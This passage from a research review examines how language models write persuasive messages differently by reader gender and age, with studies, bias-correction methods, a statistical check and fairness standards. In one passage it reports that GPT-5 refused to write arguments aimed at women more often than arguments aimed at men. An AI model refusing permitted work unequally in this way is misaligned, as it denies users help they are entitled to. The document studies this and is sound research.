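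*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) applies a similar approach to 13 user attributes in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B. The method subtracts the average state for one group from the average for another, then adds the difference to the model's state. The experiment also includes random changes, a useful control because any large enough change could affect the wording.

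These experiments concern the person using the chatbot, who is usually not the person reading the persuasive message. A more relevant experiment would keep "my sister" in the prompt but shift the model's internal state towards "my brother". If the message became less warm, the model's representation of the reader's gender would be part of the cause. Running the experiment on base and tuned versions could also help show when the model acquired the link between gender and warmth.

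### Fairness instructions and selective rewriting

Wan and Chang tested two corrections on biographies, professor reviews and reference letters, using 96 prompts for each type of text. The first added a fairness instruction to the end of the prompt. In the second, selective rewriting, a classifier picked out communal sentences and the model rewrote them to be more agentic. For example, in one review an accounting professor "goes out of her way to make sure that everyone is keeping up", and in the rewritten version she does so "by implementing effective teaching strategies".

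The figures below measure the gender gap in agency as a variance, and 0 means no gap.

| Model | Text | Original | Fairness instruction | Selective rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Biographies | 21.93 | 29.55 | 6.59 |
| | Reviews | 6.35 | 15.50 | 9.91 |
| | Letters | 40.99 | 3.15 | 13.33 |
| Mistral | Biographies | 45.08 | 29.22 | 17.40 |
| | Reviews | 0.05 | 103.77 | 31.84 |
| | Letters | 38.76 | 89.50 | 31.16 |
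| Llama 3 | Biographies | 14.28 | 60.12 | 18.47 |
| | Reviews | 16.26 | 2.85 | 8.92 |
| | Letters | 21.60 | 27.58 | 1.66 |

The fairness instruction increased the gap in six of the nine cases, and rewriting increased it in three. The average variance rose from 22.8 to 40.1 with the instruction but fell to 15.5 with rewriting. A variance of *V* corresponds to a gap of √(2*V*) percentage points. For Mistral's letters, the gap between men's and women's agentic-minus-communal scores was about 8.8 points originally, 13.4 with the instruction and 7.9 with rewriting.

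The samples were small, and some of the original figures look like flukes. Mistral's reviews had a variance of 0.05 in this sample but 36.61 in the full audit, which used 600 prompts, so almost any change would look harmful next to the smaller figure. Compared with the full audit, rewriting lowered the variance in all nine cases, while the instruction raised it for Mistral's reviews and letters and Llama's biographies. This comparison is imperfect because the full audit included many other prompts. It still suggests that fairness instructions are unreliable, though they may be harmful less often than the six cases out of nine in the small samples imply.

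Rewriting can also raise agency without closing the gap between men and women. In Mistral's reviews, the share of agentic sentences rose by about 19 percentage points for both men and women, and men's average lead hardly changed, from 4.1 points to 4.0. Men's lead grew from 4 points to 17 among Black professors, while women went from 5 points behind to 5 points ahead among Hispanic professors.

The method would need changes before use on persuasive messages. Making every communal sentence more agentic could remove the affection from a message to a sister, which may be its best part. The method also would not address hedges, because its classifier detects only agentic and communal language.

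### Other ways to edit or retrain

Selective rewriting builds on earlier work such as *PowerTransformer* (2020), which revises sentences in stories to give a character more or less agency. The system is allowed to change what happens in the story, because a paraphrase that kept the full meaning could also keep the bias. In persuasive text, such changes could introduce false claims.

*The "10th Juror"* (2026) takes the opposite approach with biased sentences in Dutch policy documents. It prompts a model to make the smallest edits that remove the bias and to add no facts, numbers or causal claims. This better suits messages whose facts must stay the same. But small edits would not help much where a model gives women and men different reasons, as Llama did on the carbon tax.

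Another option is to retrain the model. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenderCARE*, wrote texts that described each gender group favourably, had experts and GPT-4 review them, and used the texts to adjust a small part of each model. Across 17 models, measured gender bias fell by more than 35% on average, while scores on general language tests changed by less than 2%.

That is a large improvement, but much of Tang and colleagues' testing measured open hostility. One test had models choose between words such as "shitty" and "excellent" to describe a man, and others scored toxicity and regard for the group. Such tests miss differences in warmth or certainty. For targeted messages, a more suitable training set would give the same good reply to requests that differ only in the recipient's gender.

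Wan and Chang, *PowerTransformer* and *GenderCARE* deal with text about people, and *The "10th Juror"* deals with policy documents. None of the measured reductions concerns age.

### A check with three recipients

Anyone with access to a model can check how it responds to a particular request. For example, they could ask for a message persuading "my brother", "my sister" or "my sibling" to learn a language, and generate 20 messages for each in separate conversations. They would then replace words that reveal the recipient's gender, shuffle the messages and score their warmth from 0 to 10.

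The sender's details should stay the same throughout, because in *Unmasking Implicit Bias* the identity a model adopted changed its replies more than the identity of the person it addressed. That study also set the models' randomness to zero, so it could not compare the effect of an identity with the ordinary variation between repeated replies. This check should use the normal setting so that it can make that comparison.

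Next, the user repeats the test with the instruction "change the content only where the facts differ". The average scores below are invented, with a standard deviation of 1 within each set of 20 messages.

| Prompt | Brother | Sibling | Sister | Sister minus brother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| With the instruction | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 0.2 |

The standard error of the difference between two averages is √(2/20), or about 0.32. With the original prompt, the gap between the sister and brother scores is about 3.2 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between the sibling and brother scores is only 0.3 standard errors, so the model seems to add warmth for a sister. A sibling score close to the sister's would have suggested that the model removes warmth for a brother, and a score halfway between the two would have suggested that it does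 both.

However, the model may not treat "my sibling" as gender-neutral. Rampazzo and colleagues found that models tended to write female profiles when the prompt gave no gender, while *Unmasking Implicit Bias* found that replies to prompts without demographic details most resembled those for middle-aged men. The default may depend on the task. If messages to the sibling often say "bro", the model is probably assuming a brother, and the comparison shows its default reader but not how it writes when it assumes no gender.

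A difference of less than about two standard errors would not prove that gender has no effect. With 20 messages per recipient, the check can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The certainty gaps in Islam's climate messages were about 0.3 standard deviations, and detecting gaps that small would take around 180 messages per recipient. The result also applies only to this request, so a broader conclusion would require testing several others.

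With the added instruction, the gap in the example shrinks from 1.0 to 0.2. This suggests that the model can write nearly the same message to both recipients and that most of the original difference was optional. But the reduction of 0.8 has a standard error of √(4/20), or 0.45, so it could be due to chance. With 50 messages per recipient, the same reduction would be 2.8 standard errors, which would be much more convincing.

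If the gap stayed the same, the model might have a persistent habit, or it might treat gender as one of the facts that differ. Repeating the test with "ignore the recipient's gender" would help distinguish these explanations. The instruction could also widen the gap, as the fairness instruction seems to have done in Mistral's letters. A gap could close because the messages to all three became colder, so the averages matter as well as the difference. The check cannot show whether the habit came from training text or post-training.

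The same check works for age, with a 25-year-old friend, a 70-year-old friend and a friend of unspecified age. The results are harder to interpret because age affects more of the relevant facts than gender does. A request to borrow a ladder would be a better test than one about savings, since there is little reason to word it differently for a 70-year-old.

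## What the asymmetries imply for fairness

Writing differently to different people is not always unfair. If a health risk rises with age, a writer has good reason to tell a 70-year-old something that a 30-year-old doesn't need to hear. But a reader's gender is a poor reason to make the same claim sound less certain. People disagree about the cases in between, and there is little evidence to settle the disagreement.

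### Equal treatment, adaptation and judging case by case

On the equal-treatment view, any difference caused only by the recipient's gender or age is a bias. A coworker's gender is irrelevant to a request to swap lunch shifts, so a warmer or blunter version can only come from a generalisation about women or men. The rule is easy to test by comparing the responses to two prompts that differ only in the recipient's gender or age. A model that writes more softly to women also affects more readers than one person who does the same, because it does so for everyone who uses it.

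However, equal treatment can mean ignoring differences that matter. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that a model could pass 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for treating groups differently. In one of these, a shop bans employees from wearing headwear, and the model must say which the shop could legally refuse to allow, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap, because American employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice.

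This example depends on a legal duty, and others in the set depend on facts or explicitly stated values. These examples support telling older people about age-related risks, but not making a lunch request warmer because the coworker is a woman.

Models may also use equal treatment as a shortcut. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) describes a method in which a model identifies the group differences that matter before making a decision. The method improved results for ten models on four benchmarks. A similar approach might work for persuasive messages, with the model first deciding whether the recipient's age or gender matters to the request, but nobody has tested this.

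On the adaptation view, fitting a message to its reader is ordinary good communication. In *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023) asked 491 people in the United States about automatic reply suggestions to messages that varied in names, family roles, countries, dialect or style. Those who favoured adaptation said it made replies more natural and respected social norms. One objected to a reply that called a father "man", because most people "would not address their father as if he were a peer".

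But the participants disagreed about what the norms were. Some thought family members could be casual with each other, while others worried about being too informal with a father. Many opponents of adaptation feared false assumptions, and one wrote "DON'T ASSUME ANYTHING". The participants were choosing replies to send, so their answers show what senders find appropriate, which may not be what recipients want.

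One compromise is to personalise only on request, which *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) proposes for models that respond to speech. This works less well for persuasion, because the sender requests the tailoring and the reader has no say.

Their benchmark also shows how hard it is to find uncontroversial ways to tailor text by age or gender. It rewards different answers for children and adults, but it has no separate style for elderly people because defining one would require assumptions about their abilities. For gender, it covers only health questions that depend on biological sex and products labelled for men or women. When the researchers stated the speaker's age or gender in the prompt, the eight models they tested personalised better on request but also stereotyped more.

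A third view judges each difference by whether it is based on something true of the reader, whether it leaves the reader worse informed or less free to refuse, and whether the reader would mind seeing both versions and learning why they differ. This approach can allow a warning to a 70-year-old about a risk at that age and reject an unexplained hedge in text written for women.

Each test has a weakness. A reader may accept a condescending message because such messages are familiar, and few studies measure effects on readers. Acceptance also depends on disclosure, which models don't reliably provide. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) found that users' race influenced chatbots' recommendations but that the chatbots' replies obscured this.

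Text can be unfair to a group even when its assumptions about that group are accurate. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) gives the example of an image search for "doctors" that returned mostly men. The results roughly matched the American workforce at the time, but arguably reinforced the lower status of women. Similarly, even if women do more of the household budgeting, a model could do harm by appealing to that role whenever it writes to a woman.

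### Representational harm

Representational harm comes from how a system portrays or addresses a group, rather than from what it gives or denies the group's members. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) say that it occurs when a system's output helps to entrench a harmful social hierarchy. They define stereotyping, whether flattering or not, as treating the members of a group as like one another and unlike other people, while implying that the shared trait marks a genuine member.

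Llama's argument against a carbon tax opens with "As a woman, you understand the importance of budgeting", which fits this definition well because it attributes a trait to women in general and implies that any real woman has it. The message in which the writer looks forward to "quality time together" with a sister is harder to classify, because it makes no claim about women and would be unremarkable if sent to a brother. Any harm comes from the pattern across many messages, which no single reader sees.

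There is good evidence of such a pattern for gender and weaker evidence for age, but evidence of its effect on readers is missing. *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (2024) called for research on this question, and Pauli and colleagues left harm to individuals and groups outside the scope of their study.

Corvi and colleagues argue that an output that reproduces a harmful hierarchy entrenches it as soon as a model generates the text. A sceptic could object that this makes such outputs harmful by definition, when a slightly warmer lunch request may not affect anyone's status. Changes in readers' beliefs and feelings, which Corvi and colleagues treat as further effects, are easier to test.

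Engelmann and Susser take a more demanding standard from the philosopher Nancy Fraser. They ask whether a portrayal makes it harder for people to take part in society as equals. Political arguments that keep appealing to women as mothers suggest that women's political interests are mainly domestic, so by this standard they are more worrying than an affectionate note to a friend.

### Pressure, information and access to help

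Persuasive pressure would be unequal if models pushed one group harder than another to change its mind. The evidence on wording is mixed, since Islam's study found more certainty in messages to men but slightly more commands in messages to women. Trials of tailored text suggest that differences of this size have little effect on the average reader. No trial has had men and women read both the messages models write for women and those they write for men, and asked whether they felt pushed.

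The best evidence of unequal information comes from Llama's political arguments. "Disproportionately" appears 28 times in the arguments written for women and five times in those written for men, and "equality" appears 25 times for women and five for men. The carbon-tax argument for women says the tax would "disproportionately affect women", but the argument for men omits this claim. The study did not check the arguments' claims. If this one is true, men miss a relevant fact, and if it is false, only women are misled.

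Personalised advice can also leave out useful information. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models included fewer useful items when they had a profile of the user. When users asked for advice, the chance of omission varied with their gender, age and physical health. Researchers could test whether persuasive messages have the same problem by listing the facts and reasons in each message and checking whether they are true.

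GPT-5 refused to write arguments aimed at women more often than arguments aimed at men, which is the clearest case of unequal access to help. The immediate effect is on the sender, who doesn't get that help. Women may miss useful arguments or be spared manipulation. Neither main study reports refusal rates by age.

A little evidence on age comes from ordinary questions to chatbots. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, a 2026 comparison of ways to signal a user's identity, found that most differences between age groups were small. On one set of questions about benefits, answers for people aged 18–34 and those over 55 differed significantly when the user's message stated the age, but not when the system prompt did. The effect of age may therefore depend on where the prompt mentions it.

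### Who is worse off?

Even where a difference is well established, it is often unclear which group it harms. Firm language could show respect for men's ability to weigh a plain claim and make up their own minds, or it could put more pressure on them by leaving less room for doubt. Hedged language could give women a weaker case or a more honest one.

Which reader is treated worse depends partly on the facts. Suppose a model tells a man that solar panels "will cut your bill" and tells a woman that they "might". If savings vary from house to house, the woman's message is accurate and the man's is misleading. If the installer guarantees a saving, the woman's message undersells the offer. Neither main study checked whether the certainty of the messages matched the strength of the evidence for their claims.

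Whether a difference is unfair also depends on whose interests the message serves. A weaker message about a useful medical test could harm a woman's health, while a weaker sales pitch for a bad investment could save her money. Warmth is also ambiguous, because the emotional appeals category in Pauli and colleagues' study includes guilt and fear as well as joy and bonding. A higher score for women could therefore mean that the messages are kinder or more manipulative.

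### Three standards for a vaccination message

Suppose a clinic asks a model to write flu vaccination invitations to a 30-year-old man and a 70-year-old woman. The clinic could aim for the same wording, the same strength of argument or the same effect in both. The figures below are invented.

| | Man of 30 | Woman of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions per 10,000 such people, unvaccinated | 5 | 100 |
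| Hospital admissions per 10,000 such people, vaccinated | 3 | 60 |
| Share who would get vaccinated without a message | 45% | 75% |
| Share who would get vaccinated after an identical message | 50% | 77% |

One option is to give both people the same sentence, such as "The vaccine cuts your risk of going to hospital with flu by 40%", which is true for both. This is easy to check and keeps out stereotypes about the reader. But it doesn't show that vaccination prevents 40 admissions per 10,000 women of 70 and only two per 10,000 men of 30. Giving both readers the woman's figures would mislead the man.

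Fairness could require the **same strength of argument** for both readers. If this means that both messages must sound equally compelling, the model has to exaggerate the benefit to the man or play it down to the woman. It makes more sense to require both messages to be equally faithful to the evidence. The woman's message will then be stronger because her benefit is larger. The two messages can contain different numbers, but they should express the same confidence in the 40% reduction, which is equally well established for both readers in this example. Writing "will" to him and "might" to her would fail this standard. The drawback is that someone has to assess the evidence, so counting words isn't enough.

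The identical message raises vaccination by five percentage points among the men and two among the women. Having the same effect on both groups could mean equal increases or equal final rates. The clinic would have to press the women harder to equalize the increases, although they are already more willing. It would have to press the men harder to equalize the final rates, although they benefit less.

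Counting the admissions prevented gives yet another answer. If 10,000 people of each kind receive the message, it persuades 500 men and 200 women, and prevents

500 × 2/10,000 = 0.1 admissions among the men, and

200 × 40/10,000 = 0.8 among the women.

The message persuades fewer women than men but prevents eight times as many admissions among women. "The same effect" could therefore mean equal persuasion or equal numbers of admissions prevented, and pursuing it could put extra pressure on people who have good reasons to refuse.

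For this message, the best standard seems to be that every version is equally faithful to the evidence. Using the same wording is a better default for a lunch-shift request, where no relevant fact differs between recipients. Unequal effects are still worth measuring because they can reveal that one group finds a message confusing or insulting.

The example changes age and gender together, so the clinic should also look at messages for a man of 70 and a woman of 30. If the risk at 70 is the same for both sexes, the two 70-year-olds should receive nearly the same text. Their age could not explain any extra warmth or hedging in the woman's version.

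### People whom averages misdescribe

Even an accurate average says little about one reader. Suppose women like warm wording more than men do by half a standard deviation, a moderate difference, and that preferences in both groups follow a normal distribution. The chance that a randomly chosen woman likes it more than a randomly chosen man is

Φ(0.5 / √2) ≈ 0.64,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In 36% of such pairs, the man would like warm wording more. A model that always wrote more warmly to women would get these pairs the wrong way round. The half standard deviation is an assumption, and the real difference could be smaller or absent.

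Demographic profiles may encourage this kind of mistake. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) concludes that they lead models to stereotype people instead of personalising. GPT-5.1's answers for two age groups tended to differ more when the groups were further apart in age (correlation 0.64), which suggests that it based its answers on a typical person of each age. Llama 3.1 8B did not show this trend. Real conversation histories partly offset the stereotyping, so a few facts about a particular 70-year-old may be more useful to a model than her age and gender.

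### Non-binary readers and combinations of age and gender

The two main studies leave out non-binary readers. A tool that offered only "female" and "male" would force these readers to accept a label that isn't theirs. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) lists denying people the opportunity to identify themselves as a representational harm.

Adding a third gender option wouldn't guarantee fair treatment. Engelmann and Susser quote Fraser's warning that people can lose equal standing if others burden them with "excessive ascribed 'difference'" or fail to acknowledge what is distinctive about them. A model could make the first mistake by making every message to a non-binary reader about identity, or the second by writing as though the reader were a man.

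The savings slogans that Yilmaz and Ashqar collected include some for "a non-binary individual". Their printed example is "Save with Confidence, Embrace Your Unique Journey!" The second half is arguably more about identity than saving. One slogan can't establish a pattern, and the study's word counts are too unreliable to establish one either. How models write to non-binary readers therefore remains almost unknown.

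Combinations of age and gender are easier to study, because Islam's messages already vary both. Each model wrote 55 context-rich messages for every combination, such as women over 65. A researcher could use these to test whether the gap between women and men is larger at 65 and over than at 18–24. This compares four averages, so the standard error is √(4/55), or 0.27 standard deviations. The test would reliably detect a change in the gap only if it were at least about 0.76 standard deviations, which is more than twice the gender gap in certainty. Detecting a change of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 350 messages for each combination.

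### Law on targeted advertising

The law treats advertising differently from private messages. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers discrimination in lending, and the CFPB's 2026 final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, amends the provisions on disparate impact, where a neutral practice affects one group worse than another, and on discouraging people from applying for credit. The law firm Venable explains in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) that the rule effectively ends liability for disparate impact under the Act and narrows the ban on discouragement to statements of intent to discriminate. Both changes could matter to a lender whose model writes less encouraging loan advertisements for women or older people. The European Union's regulation on political advertising, published on EUR-Lex, covers targeting based on personal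 data, including data that advertisers observe or infer, and aims to let voters know how and why advertisers target them. A party might not use any voter's personal data when it asks a model for an argument "targeting a female audience", but it would if it then relied on such data to choose which women see the argument.
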